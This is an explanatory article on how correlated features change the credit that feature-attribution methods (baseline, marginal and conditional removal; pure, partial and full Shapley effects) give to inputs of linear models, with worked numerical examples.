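# Pure, partial and full feature effects: how correlated inputs change which features a linear explanation credits

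## A known model, correlated inputs and the question of credit

A feature-based explanation takes one prediction of a statistical or machine-learning model and attaches a number to each of the model's inputs, its features, for how much that feature contributed. People mostly want such explanations for models too complicated to read. But the explanations can disagree even about a model that fits on one line. Take four features and a model that computes

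F(x) = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃.

The fourth feature, x₄, is absent from the formula, and changing it never changes the output. Suppose that the four features are strongly correlated, with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, and that all four have the value 1 for the input in question. The prediction is then 6. One standard explanation credits x₁ with 5.6 and x₄ with 5.4. Two other standard explanations credit x₁ with 2 and x₄ with nothing. All of them start from the same formula and the same input, and none contains a slip in the arithmetic. (The 5.6 and the 5.4 overlap, so they are not shares of the 6.)

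The example comes from *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025), which also provides the vocabulary to describe exactly where the two sets of numbers differ.

### The model and its coefficients

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, called its coefficient, and adds up the results, sometimes with a constant. A feature's coefficient is the change in the output when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Here the coefficients are 2, 2, 2 and 0.

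Multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value minus its average seems an obvious way to explain a model like this. If every feature averages 0, that gives 2 for each of the first three features and 0 for x₄, and the four numbers add up to the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among features, excludes linear models on the grounds that people can interpret them without such methods.

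The linear case is a good test because we know the model computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃, so any disagreement between explanations must come from different definitions of credit. When two explanations of a neural network disagree, it is hard to tell whether one is wrong about the network or whether they answer different questions. Such disagreements are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both rank the features in the same order.

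To rule out a mismatch between the fitted model and the formula, Fumagalli and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of the four features and computed the target as 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ plus a little random error. They then fitted a correctly specified model, one with the same terms as the process that generated the data. On another 10,000 samples, the fitted model explained more than 99% of the variation in the target.

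Correct specification matters more than usual when features are correlated. If someone fitted the same target at a correlation of 0.9 but left out x₃, ordinary least squares would give x₄ a coefficient of about 0.64, because x₄ would stand in for part of the missing feature. That model would use x₄, so credit for x₄ would be unsurprising. In the example, x₄ gets 5.4 even though its coefficient is zero.

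### Correlation and the conditional mean

The mean of a variable is its average, and its variance is the average squared difference from that mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their differences from their means, and it is positive when the two tend to be high or low together. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the variables' units.

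When two variables are correlated, the value of one is evidence about the other. The conditional mean expresses this: it is the average of one variable among only those cases in which the other has a particular value. For Gaussian variables (jointly normal ones, whose scatterplot is an elliptical cloud) the conditional mean follows a straight line:

mean of Y given X = x: (mean of Y) + (covariance of X and Y ÷ variance of X) × (x − mean of X).

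The slope of the line is the covariance divided by the variance of the given variable. The Penn State lesson *Multivariate Conditional Distribution and Partial Correlation* calculates this for the weights and heights of male college students. The mean weight is 175 pounds, the mean height is 71 inches, the covariance is 40 and the variance of height is 8. The slope is therefore 40 ÷ 8 = 5 pounds per inch, and men who are 70 inches tall weigh 170 pounds on average.

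The slope describes groups of men, so it doesn't imply that a man who grew an inch would gain five pounds. We can also guess height from weight, and the calculation doesn't require weight to cause height. The variance of weight in the same example is 550, so the slope is 40 ÷ 550, or about 0.07 inches per pound. Men who weigh 230 pounds, 55 above the mean, have an average height of 75 inches.

The textbook chapter *The Regression Equation* derives that the slope equals the correlation when both variables are in standard units, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In Francis Galton's data, which the chapter cites, the heights of fathers and sons had a correlation of about 0.5, so fathers two standard deviations above average had sons who were, on average, one standard deviation above. Fumagalli and colleagues gave all four of their features mean 0 and variance 1, so in the puzzle the slope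 between any two features equals their correlation.

The experiment used correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The zero case is a clean baseline only because the features are Gaussian. For jointly normal variables, zero correlation implies independence, so one variable carries no information about the other. The chapter *Bivariate Normal distributions* gives an example of how this can fail without joint normality, in which a coin flip determines whether to reverse the sign of a normal variable. The original and the result are uncorrelated, but the absolute value of one can be read exactly from the other.

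### The restricted prediction

Explaining a single prediction means working out what each feature contributed for that one input. The natural way to measure a feature's contribution is to compare the prediction with the prediction without that feature. But the model has no output when a feature's value is missing, so some rule has to fill it in.

The restricted prediction makes this precise. Let S be the set of features that count as known. The restricted prediction F_S(x) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the values they have in the explained instance x and the remaining features vary. Fumagalli and colleagues write it as

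F_S(x) = ∫ F(x) dP(x₋ₛ),

where x₋ₛ stands for the features outside S and P for the distribution from which the explanation takes their values. If S contains every feature, nothing is left to average and F_S(x) is the prediction itself, 6 in the example. If S is empty, F_S(x) is the output with which the explanation starts before it knows anything about the instance, here 0. Credit is always some comparison between restricted predictions with the feature in S and restricted predictions without it.

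The model stays fixed throughout. Some methods instead fit a new model to the features in S alone. Fumagalli and colleagues leave retraining out of their main framework. Retraining would make the explanation depend on the fitting procedure as well as the model.

For a linear model the integral collapses into something much simpler. Each known feature contributes its coefficient times its actual value, and each unknown feature contributes its coefficient times whatever average P assigns to it. No other property of P matters. If only x₄ is known, then

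F_S(x) = 2m₁ + 2m₂ + 2m₃,

where m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the averages filled in for the three features that the model does use. The value of x₄ is nowhere in this expression. It can still affect the result, if the explanation lets the three averages depend on it.

The students' heights and weights show how much this matters. A trivial model that takes a man's weight and height and returns his height has a coefficient of 0 for weight. If the model is given only the weight of a 230-pound man, his height can be filled in with an average over either of two groups, and both averages are correct. The average height of all students is 71 inches, which is also the model's output with no information about him, so his weight gets no credit. The average height of students who weigh 230 pounds is 75 inches, so his weight gets credit for 4 inches even though the model ignores weight.

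There are three usual rules for P: fixed reference values, draws from background data, or draws conditioned on what is known about the instance. Sarpong and Commey call the resulting quantity the value function and describe it as "the prediction when only features in S are observed". They consider the choice of value function often the most consequential one in explanations based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the same quantity the contribution function and fills the blanks conditionally on the known features. It describes this rule, which also produced the 5.4, as the standard convention for such explanations.

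### What "unused" means

Fumagalli and colleagues call x₄ the "noise feature" in a companion experiment, whose model also multiplies some features together. The phrase can be misread because "noise" has at least three meanings in this area.

An irrelevant feature can be one that the model does not use. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) call this the global functional null in *Null importance*, a study of the different senses in which a feature can be irrelevant, meaning that the output does not depend on the feature anywhere in the input space. This is a property of the function alone, whatever the data. The simplest case is a zero coefficient in a linear model.

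It can also mean a feature that is independent of everything else, such as a column of random numbers added to a table. The scikit-learn test problem *sklearn.datasets.make_friedman1* generates ten independent inputs by default and computes the target from five of them. The other five are unused and also carry no information about the target, so the two meanings coincide and the distinction rarely matters.

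Noise can also mean random error in the target, which is not a feature and has its own setting in the same scikit-learn function. In the four-feature experiment, this error has a variance of 0.01, while the variance of 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ is 12 with uncorrelated features and larger with correlated ones. The error is far too small to account for a credit of 5.4.

Only the first meaning applies to x₄, and "unused feature" is the safer name. When the inputs are correlated at 0.9, x₄ is far from random noise. Its correlation with the target is 0.93, compared with 0.97 for each feature the model uses. Predicting the target from x₄ alone would therefore be only slightly less accurate than predicting it from any one of those features.

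Raskutti and colleagues also distinguish between marginally and conditionally null features. A feature is marginally null if it is independent of the outcome, and conditionally null if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known. In the correlated settings, x₄ is conditionally null, because x₁, x₂ and x₃ already determine the target up to random error, but it is not marginally null. Whether x₄ is relevant therefore depends on the definition used, even for someone who knows both the model and the process that generated the data.

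### Where the vocabulary comes from

Fumagalli and colleagues presented their framework at the AISTATS 2025 conference. They argued that researchers had kept inventing explanation methods to fix the faults of earlier ones, leaving many methods with no clear account of how they were related or which one a user should pick. Their framework uses two older bodies of theory to describe the methods in common terms.

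One of these is functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which goes back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. It splits a function into a constant, a piece for each feature, a piece for each pair, and so on up to a piece for all the features together. The split depends on the distribution used for averaging, so one function can have several decompositions. The other is cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a payoff among players who can form coalitions. Lloyd Shapley published his rule for dividing the payoff in 1953. In an explanation, the features are the players, and the payoff of a coalition S is the restricted prediction F_S(x).

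The two theories fit together because both can start from F_S. Fumagalli and colleagues show that the functional ANOVA component for a group of features, evaluated at the explained instance, equals the group's pure contribution in game theory. This is the part of the payoff that no smaller group within it can account for.

The framework leaves two choices open when explaining one prediction feature by feature. The first is how much the distribution of the features affects the explanation, which is the choice of P. The second is how much the explanation includes higher-order interactions, the parts that belong jointly to two or more features. In practice, the second choice is whether to score a feature alone, on average over all the orders in which features can become known, or after all the others.

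When the features are uncorrelated, the credits in the linear example don't depend on how the explanation fills in unknown features or how it scores each feature, provided that any fixed reference values are the means. Each feature gets its coefficient times its distance from the mean, so x₁ gets 2 and x₄ gets 0. The credits of 5.6 and 5.4 arise when the correlation is 0.9 and the explanation fills in the unknown features conditionally on the known ones and scores each feature alone.

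## Three ways to remove a feature: baseline, background data and conditional distribution

Fumagalli and colleagues formally define the three rules for filling in unknown features. Below, x_S stands for the explained instance's values of the known features, and the subscript −S marks the unknown ones.

Baseline removal takes one fixed reference value per feature from a baseline b:

F_S(x) = F(x_S, b₋ₛ).

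We keep the instance's values for the known features, copy the rest from the baseline b and run the model once on this hybrid input. The output is the restricted prediction, with no averaging needed.

Marginal removal needs background data, a sample of rows that often comes from the training or test set:

F_S(x) = E[F(x_S, X₋ₛ)],

where E means the average and X is a random row. We take each background row, overwrite its values for the known features with the instance's values, run the model on the result and average the outputs. The known values have no influence on which rows we use. Fumagalli and colleagues averaged over 512 rows for each restricted prediction.

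Conditional removal averages the model's output only over inputs that agree with the instance on everything known:

F_S(x) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S],

where the bar means "given that". This rule needs the distribution of the unknown features for any combination of known values. Exact matches are rare when features are continuous, so users normally have to estimate that distribution. In the four-feature experiment, Fumagalli and colleagues could use the true one, because they had generated the inputs themselves.

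*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) notes that marginal removal is also called "interventional" and conditional removal "observational". Marginal removal is called "interventional" because we set some of the model's inputs by hand, regardless of how they usually relate to the others.

A small data set shows how the rules differ. Suppose it has six rows with two features each: (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 1). The model computes x₁ + 2x₂, the instance is (1, 1) and only x₁ is known.

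| Removal rule | Model inputs once x₁ is known | Output with nothing known | Output with x₁ known | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline at (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal | (1, 0) three times, (1, 1) three times | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | (1, 0) once, (1, 1) twice | 1.5 | 2.33 | 0.83 |

The marginal rule uses all six rows, and x₂ is 1 in half of them. The conditional rule uses only the three rows where x₁ is 1, and x₂ is 1 in two of those. The extra 0.33 comes entirely from this difference in x₂.

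### One baseline or many

Baseline removal is exact and takes little compute, but the choice of baseline can be arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains a linear model's output for a man, with height, weight and gender as inputs and a baseline of all zeros. Gender gets no credit if men are coded as 0, because the man's value matches the baseline, but it gets a credit of −10 in an equivalent model where men are coded as 1. A baseline at the means gives the same credit under both codings, but it describes a person who is half male and half female.

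Some models have no neutral input to serve as a baseline. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a language model that scores film reviews from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). They removed words by replacing them with the placeholder the model uses for hidden words. With every word hidden, the score was still about 0.54, so a word's credit in this setup measures a change from a fairly positive starting point.

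Marginal removal treats each row of the background data as a baseline and averages the resulting restricted predictions. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) therefore describes it as a random-baseline method. *The Explanation Game* (2019) uses the same relationship in reverse, breaking explanations down into comparisons with single reference inputs.

Someone still has to choose the background rows, and that choice determines what the prediction is compared with. Chen and colleagues mention explaining an older man's risk of death relative to other older men. Marginal removal can credit his sex if the background data covers the whole population, but not if it contains only older men, because then every row has the same value for sex.

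### Credit borrowed through correlation

The linear model F(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ with two Gaussian features can be worked out by hand. Let the features have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance σ₁₂. When x₁ becomes known and x₂ stays unknown, the change in the restricted prediction is its value with x₁ known minus its value with nothing known.

Under baseline removal, x₂ has the value b₂ both before and after, so its term cancels:

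(β₁x₁ + β₂b₂) − (β₁b₁ + β₂b₂) = β₁(x₁ − b₁).

Marginal removal replaces the reference values with averages, and x₂ cancels in the same way:

(β₁x₁ + β₂μ₂) − (β₁μ₁ + β₂μ₂) = β₁(x₁ − μ₁).

Under conditional removal x₂ does not cancel. Before x₁ is known, the average of x₂ is μ₂. Afterwards it is the conditional mean, μ₂ + (σ₁₂ ÷ Var X₁)(x₁ − μ₁), where Var X₁ is the variance of the first feature. The change is therefore

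β₁(x₁ − μ₁) + β₂(σ₁₂ ÷ Var X₁)(x₁ − μ₁).

The last term is the credit x₁ gets through its correlation with x₂. Learning x₁ changes our best guess about x₂, the model multiplies that change by x₂'s coefficient, β₂, and the explanation credits the result to x₁. If β₁ is zero, only this term remains, which is how a student's weight got credit for 4 inches in a model that only returns his height.

The borrowed term is β₂ times the shift in the average of x₂, whatever the shape of the relationship. The Gaussian assumption only makes that relationship a straight line. In the six-row data set, the average rises from ½ to ⅔, and doubling the difference gives the extra 0.33. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes the same mechanism in linear models with several outputs, where conditioning on one feature shifts the distribution of the others and so changes the credit.

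Borrowing also leads to double counting. When both features are known, there is nothing left to fill in, so the total change is β₁(x₁ − μ₁) + β₂(x₂ − μ₂). But the two separate conditional changes add up to this total plus a borrowed term for each feature, so the functional ANOVA component for the pair has to subtract both borrowed terms. Under conditional removal, a linear model can therefore have a nonzero component for a pair of features even though it never multiplies them, while under the other two rules that component is always zero.

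### When the rules agree

In the puzzle with the four features, two standard explanations gave x₁ a credit of 2 and x₄ nothing. They used baseline removal at the means and marginal removal, and for a linear model these have to agree. Fumagalli and colleagues prove this together with a second equivalence:

- If the model is linear, marginal removal equals baseline removal with the baseline at the means.
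- If the features are independent, conditional removal equals marginal removal.

The proof for linear models takes one line, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

E[F(x_S, X₋ₛ)] = (sum of β_i x_i over known features) + (sum of β_i μ_i over unknown features) = F(x_S, μ₋ₛ).

This doesn't use the correlations at all, so it holds at 0.9 as well as at 0.

For independent features, the known values carry no information about the unknown ones. We can therefore drop the condition:

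E[F(X) | X_S = x_S] = E[F(x_S, X₋ₛ) | X_S = x_S] = E[F(x_S, X₋ₛ)].

Here the shape of the model makes no difference, so the result also covers neural networks and decision trees.

Both steps come from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, a popular family of explanations based on the Shapley value. The paper defines SHAP with conditional removal, which is hard to compute, and offers two optional simplifications. Assuming the features are independent, one can replace the conditional average with a marginal one. If one also assumes the model is linear, a single run with the removed features set to their means gives the same result as the marginal average. For a linear model with coefficients w_j, feature j then gets a credit of w_j(x_j − E[x_j]).

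Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, objected that the independence assumption can make explanations very wrong, even for a simple linear model. The equivalences show that, with correlated features, Lundberg and Lee's linear formula is still exactly right for marginal removal. It is wrong only as an approximation to conditional removal, which Aas and colleagues took as the target. Researchers disagree about whether it should be the target.

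### Products, squares and joint draws

When features are independent, marginal removal and the mean baseline also agree for some nonlinear models. Fumagalli and colleagues show that this holds for sums of products in which no feature has a power above one, such as x₁x₂. The average of a product of independent features is the product of their averages, so averaging over the removed features again gives the same result as setting them to their means.

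Correlation breaks this, since the average of X₁X₂ is μ₁μ₂ + σ₁₂. In their companion experiment, Fumagalli and colleagues explained the model

F(x) = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

at the instance (1, 1, 1, 1). As before, all features have mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has the same correlation, here written ρ. Consider what happens under marginal removal when x₃ becomes known.

When no feature values are known, the three linear terms average 0 and x₁x₂ averages ρ. The triple product also averages 0, because reversing the sign of every feature reverses the product but doesn't change the joint distribution. The restricted prediction is therefore ρ. Once x₃ is known to be 1, its linear term contributes 2 and the triple product becomes a second x₁x₂, which also averages ρ. The restricted prediction is now 2 + 2ρ, a change of 2 + ρ. At a correlation of 0.9 the change is 2.9, while a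 baseline of zeros gives 2 at every correlation.

Marginal removal ignores only the correlation between known and unknown features, although people often describe it as ignoring correlation altogether. Here x₁ and x₂ are both unknown, so we take them from the same background row, where they tend to be high or low together. Making x₁ known changes the average output by exactly 2, whatever the correlation. Fixing x₁ removes its correlation with x₂, which subtracts ρ from the average of the pair product, but it also turns the triple product into x₂x₃, which adds ρ back. The fourth feature gets no credit because the model never uses it, so overwriting it can't change the output.

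Another option is to draw each unknown feature separately, so that x₁ might come from one row and x₂ from another. Their product would then average 0, and making x₃ known would change the restricted prediction by 2. These separate draws come from a distribution called the product of marginals. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats drawing from it as a separate removal method, alongside joint draws, default values and uniform random values. Sundararajan and Najmi call the product of marginals "contrived".

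*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses "joint-marginal" for the method that draws every feature separately, although "joint" usually means drawing features together. The analysts in that study rated this method's explanations the clearest of the variants they saw. For linear models, drawing features separately or together makes no difference, because only the features' averages affect the result.

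The removal rules can credit a squared term differently even when the features are uncorrelated. Fumagalli and colleagues also explained the model 2x₁ + x₂² + x₃³ at the same instance. With a baseline of zeros, making x₂ known changes its term from 0 to 1, so x₂ gets a credit of 1. Under marginal removal, the term starts at the average of X₂², which is the variance, 1. It stays at 1 when x₂ becomes known, so x₂ gets no credit.

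This zero arises because a value of 1 gives exactly the average square, not because the model ignores x₂. A value of 2 would get 3 under marginal removal and 4 with the baseline of zeros, and a value of 0 would get −1 under marginal removal and 0 with the baseline. The gap is always 1 because the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance, which is 1 here. The cubed term has no such gap, because the cube of a standard Gaussian variable averages 0, which is also the cube of its mean, so x₃ gets 1 under both rules.

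### Inputs that the data never contain

Marginal removal can create unrealistic hybrid inputs. In Rozenfeld's example, a model takes age and possession of a driver's licence as inputs, and the hybrids can include licensed drivers under 16. Baseline removal can do the same, since it also combines the instance's values with values from elsewhere. Using a model to predict outside the range of its data is called extrapolation.

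Such inputs are common in the four-feature example. At a correlation of 0.9, x₂ averages 0.9 among inputs with x₁ = 1, with a standard deviation of 0.44, and only about one in 150,000 of these inputs has x₂ at −1 or below. Marginal removal draws x₂ independently of x₁, so when x₁ is held at 1, about 16% of the hybrid inputs have x₂ at −1 or below. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* points out that drawing each unknown feature separately makes the problem worse, because it also breaks the correlations among the unknown features.

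This does no harm if we know the formula to be 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃, because the formula applies everywhere and the averages come out the same however odd the individual inputs are. But a flexible model that learned from data may give unreliable outputs for odd inputs, because nothing in the data constrains it there.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) demonstrated the difference with permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error grows when one feature's column is shuffled. Shuffling produces the same kind of hybrid rows as marginal removal. Hooker and Mentch generated a target from ten features with known coefficients and made only the first two features correlated. Five features, including the correlated pair, had a coefficient of 1.

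When all the features were independent, linear models, random forests (which average many decision trees) and neural networks ranked them in the same order, in line with their coefficients. When the correlation parameter for the first two features was 0.9, the linear models kept that order, but the forests and networks ranked those two above the three others with the same coefficient, and often above one with a coefficient of 1.2. More data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

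Hooker and Mentch traced the distortion using an even simpler target, x₁ plus a little random error. A second feature, x₂, had no effect on the target but was strongly correlated with x₁. The data lay along the diagonal of a square, while the shuffled points filled the whole square. Near the diagonal, the random forest had learned roughly the right pattern, but in the two empty corners its output also changed with x₂. A tree has no data in those corners, so it predicts an average from a neighbouring corner that does, and which neighbour it uses depends on how the tree happened to split. When neural networks were trained in repeated runs, their predictions varied much more from run to run in the empty corners.

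Marginal removal can also give credit to an irrelevant feature, but for a different reason than borrowing. The forest uses x₂ in the empty corners, and marginal removal describes the fitted function correctly. But no real input lies in those corners, so the credit is a poor guide to how the model makes predictions in practice.

This matters in practice because marginal removal is common. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), it is the default in recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for explaining tree-based models. The paper treats extrapolation as a real drawback when the question is which features carry information about the prediction. Rozenfeld, who prefers marginal removal, considers extrapolation a practical problem that better data or models can at least partly fix.

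Drawing replacement values conditionally avoids the strange inputs only if the conditional distribution is right. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) tested this on two uniformly distributed features with a correlation of 0.95. They predicted one feature from the other and shuffled only the prediction errors. Most of the new points stayed close to the data, but some fell outside the possible range. When they transformed both features to normal distributions before shuffling and back afterwards, all the points stayed within the data cloud. They prove that the new points follow the original distribution if the transformed features are jointly normal.

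## First, average or last: pure, partial and full effects

A removal rule gives one restricted prediction for every set of known features, so a model with four features has 16. Most explanations give a single number per feature. Reducing the 16 numbers to four requires choosing which restricted predictions to compare, and this choice can matter as much as the removal rule.

Fumagalli and colleagues define three effects, which differ in which other features are already known when feature i becomes known. Below, D is the set of all features and D∖i is that set without i.

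The pure effect is the change when i becomes known first:

F_i(x) − F_∅(x).

The full effect is the change when i becomes known last:

F(x) − F_{D∖i}(x).

The partial effect is the average change over all orders in which the features can become known. This is the Shapley value. The usual formula groups the orders by the set T of features that come before i:

sum over all sets T without i of [t! (d − t − 1)! ÷ d!] × (F_{T∪i}(x) − F_T(x)),

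where d is the number of features and t is the size of T. The factor in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T precede i. With three features, it is 1/3 when T is empty, 1/6 for each T with one feature, and 1/3 when T contains both of the others.

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets these four conditions. The credits add up to the total change, F(x) − F_∅(x). Two features that always make the same difference get the same credit. A feature that never makes a difference gets no credit. The credits for the sum of two models are the sums of the credits for each model. A feature makes a difference when it changes a restricted prediction, and restricted predictions depend on the removal rule as well as on the model's formula.

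Short descriptions of Shapley values often fail to distinguish the three effects. Sarpong and Commey describe conditional Shapley values as the change in the expected prediction when we observe x_i, which, taken literally, is the pure effect under conditional removal. They describe interventional Shapley values as the change in the prediction if we forced the feature to its baseline value, which is the full effect under baseline removal. The Shapley value averages over these cases and all those in between.

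### Splitting the prediction into parts

The three effects are easier to compare once we split the prediction into parts, one for each set of features. The part m(S) is what remains of F_S(x) after we subtract the parts of all smaller sets inside S, including the empty set, whose part is F_∅(x). For one feature and for a pair, this gives

m(1) = F_1 − F_∅,

m(12) = F_12 − F_1 − F_2 + F_∅.

The general formula adds and subtracts restricted predictions in alternation:

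m(S) = sum over all sets T inside S of (−1)^(s − t) × F_T(x),

where s and t are the sizes of S and T. This is the Möbius transform, and economists know its values as Harsanyi dividends. Each one is the share of the prediction that belongs to the whole set S and to no smaller set. The same numbers are the functional ANOVA components at the explained instance. If we add up the parts of all sets inside S, we get F_S(x) back.

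Now let the features become known one at a time. The part m(S) enters the restricted prediction at the moment when the last member of S becomes known, and the feature that completes the set gets the whole part. A feature that comes first can complete only the set that contains it alone. A feature that comes last completes every set it belongs to. Over all orders, each of the s members of S is the last to arrive equally often, so on average each gets m(S) ÷ s. Therefore:

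- pure effect of i = m(i)
- partial effect of i = m(i) + the sum of m(S) ÷ s over all larger sets S that contain i
- full effect of i = m(i) + the sum of m(S) over all larger sets S that contain i

Only the partial effects are guaranteed to add up to the prediction minus its starting point. Pure effects leave out every joint part (one that belongs to two or more features), while full effects count each joint part once for every feature it belongs to. If all the joint parts are zero, the three effects are equal. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *GRANITE* that, under the same removal rule, two of these effects can differ only by a weighted sum of joint parts.

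### An example with interactions

Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate this with the model

F(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where the three features are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. Marginal and conditional removal then agree with each other and with a baseline of zeros, and each term of the formula is exactly one part. The effects are:

| Feature | Pure | Partial | Full |
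|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ + x₁x₂/2 + x₁x₂x₃/3 | x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
| x₂ | x₂ | x₂ + x₁x₂/2 + x₁x₂x₃/3 | x₂ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
| x₃ | x₃ | x₃ + x₁x₂x₃/3 | x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ |
| Sum at (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The prediction at (1, 1, 1) is 5. We can check the partial effect of x₁ by averaging what it adds across the six orders. It adds 1 in the three orders where it comes before x₂. It adds 2 in the one order where it comes after x₂ but before x₃, because it then completes the pair. It adds 3 in the two orders where it comes last. The average is 11/6, or about 1.83, which matches 1 + 1/2 + 1/3.

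The three effects can differ in sign. At (1, −1, 2), the pure effect of x₁ is 1, its partial effect is about −0.17 and its full effect is −2. On its own, x₁ = 1 raises the output, but the two products become negative once the other features are known.

Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave the film-review model from the previous section the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", which scored about 0.81. On its own, the word "but" lowered the score slightly, so its pure effect was negative. Its partial and full effects were positive because they include its strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable". Someone who saw only the pure effects would conclude that "but" made the review more negative.

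### Closed forms for a linear model

Take F(x) = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d. Under marginal removal, the terms of the other features cancel, as in the two-feature case in the previous section. The pure, partial and full effects are therefore all

β_i(x_i − μ_i),

where μ_i is the mean of feature i, and all the joint parts are zero. If the model also contains products of two features, this expression is still what the linear term contributes to the marginal Shapley value, as *Linked shrinkage to improve estimation of interaction effects in regression models* (2023) notes, and the products contribute separately.

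Under conditional removal, the order matters. If x_i becomes known first and the features are Gaussian, it gets its own term plus one borrowed term for each of the other features. The sum is the pure effect:

[Cov(X_i, F) ÷ Var(X_i)] × (x_i − μ_i).

The factor in square brackets is the slope from regressing the model's output on x_i alone. Apley (2016) makes the same comparison in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* and warns of omitted variable bias, in which a regression that leaves out correlated predictors attributes part of their effect to the predictor it keeps.

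If x_i becomes known last, there is only one value left to fill in. The terms of all the other features cancel, and the full effect is

β_i × (x_i − E[X_i | all other features]).

The feature gets credit only for the difference between its value and its expected value given the other features. This formula holds even if the features aren't Gaussian, because it follows from the linearity of the model alone.

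The partial effect has a simple form when there are two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. There are only two orders, so it is the average of the pure and full effects. For x₁ this is

β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

When both features have the value 1, correlation moves their credits towards each other. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) shows this with the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the instance (1, 1, 1). With independent features, the conditional Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3. If only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, at 0.9, the formula gives 1, 2.45 and 2.55. The credit for x₂ is the average of a pure effect of 4.7 and a full effect of 0.2, and the credit for x₃ is the average of 4.8 and 0.3.

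Without Gaussian features, the pure effect can be curved even where the model is a straight line. In an example from Herbinger and colleagues, the model is 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄. The feature x₃ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and x₄ equals x₃ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The first two features are independent of these and of each other. Under conditional removal, the pure effect of x₄ is 2x₄ plus the average of x₃ given x₄, which follows an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. At x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 2, that comes to about 4.96, compared with 4 under marginal removal. The full effect is 2(x₄ − x₃), which is 2. (The paper's own table repeats the pure effect in the row for the full effect, which doesn't follow from its definition.)

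### What this means for an unused feature

An unused feature has β_i = 0, so its full effect is zero. The full effect is zero in any model that ignores the feature, linear or not, because the output is already determined once all the other features are known.

The pure effect is zero only if Cov(X_i, F) is zero or the feature is at its mean. Otherwise, even a feature the model doesn't use gets credit when it comes first. The 5.4 for x₄ in the four-feature puzzle is an example.

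The partial effect averages the feature's zero change in last place with its changes in earlier places, so it usually isn't zero either. This is consistent with Shapley's condition that a feature which never makes a difference gets nothing, because under conditional removal, learning the feature's value can change some restricted predictions. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, point out that a feature absent from the model meets the condition under marginal removal but not, in general, under conditional removal.

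### An interaction that the model does not contain

If the pure effect of an unused feature is positive and its full effect is zero, then some joint part must be negative. The simplest example is F(x) = 2x₁ with a second, unused feature. Both features are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the instance is (1, 1). Conditional removal gives these restricted predictions:

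| Known features | Restricted prediction | New part |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| both | 2 | −1.8 |

The last part, the pair's joint part, is 2 − 2 − 1.8 = −1.8, almost as large in magnitude as the prediction. It corrects the double counting described in the previous section. The partial effects are therefore 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 for x₁ and 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9 for x₂. The full effects are 0.2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

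Scoring the two features as a group avoids the problem in this example. The pair gets a score of 2, and there is no other group for it to overlap with.

The sign of the joint part at a single input does not show whether the features are redundant. Here, the joint part is −1.8x₂. At (1, −1), estimating x₁ from x₂ alone gives about −0.9 and a restricted prediction of −1.8. The joint part is +1.8, which cancels this misleading prediction. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) distinguish synergy from redundancy by the sign of a quantity that includes covariances over the whole distribution, which is positive for synergy and negative for redundancy. In this example, the covariance between the joint part and the output is −3.24, so the features are redundant overall even though the joint part is positive for some inputs.

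The same thing happens if the model uses both features. For F(x) = x₁ + x₂ with correlation ρ, *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and Back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) derives the parts (1 + ρ)x₁, (1 + ρ)x₂ and −ρ(x₁ + x₂). The Shapley value of x₁ then also depends on x₂, although the two features enter the model separately.

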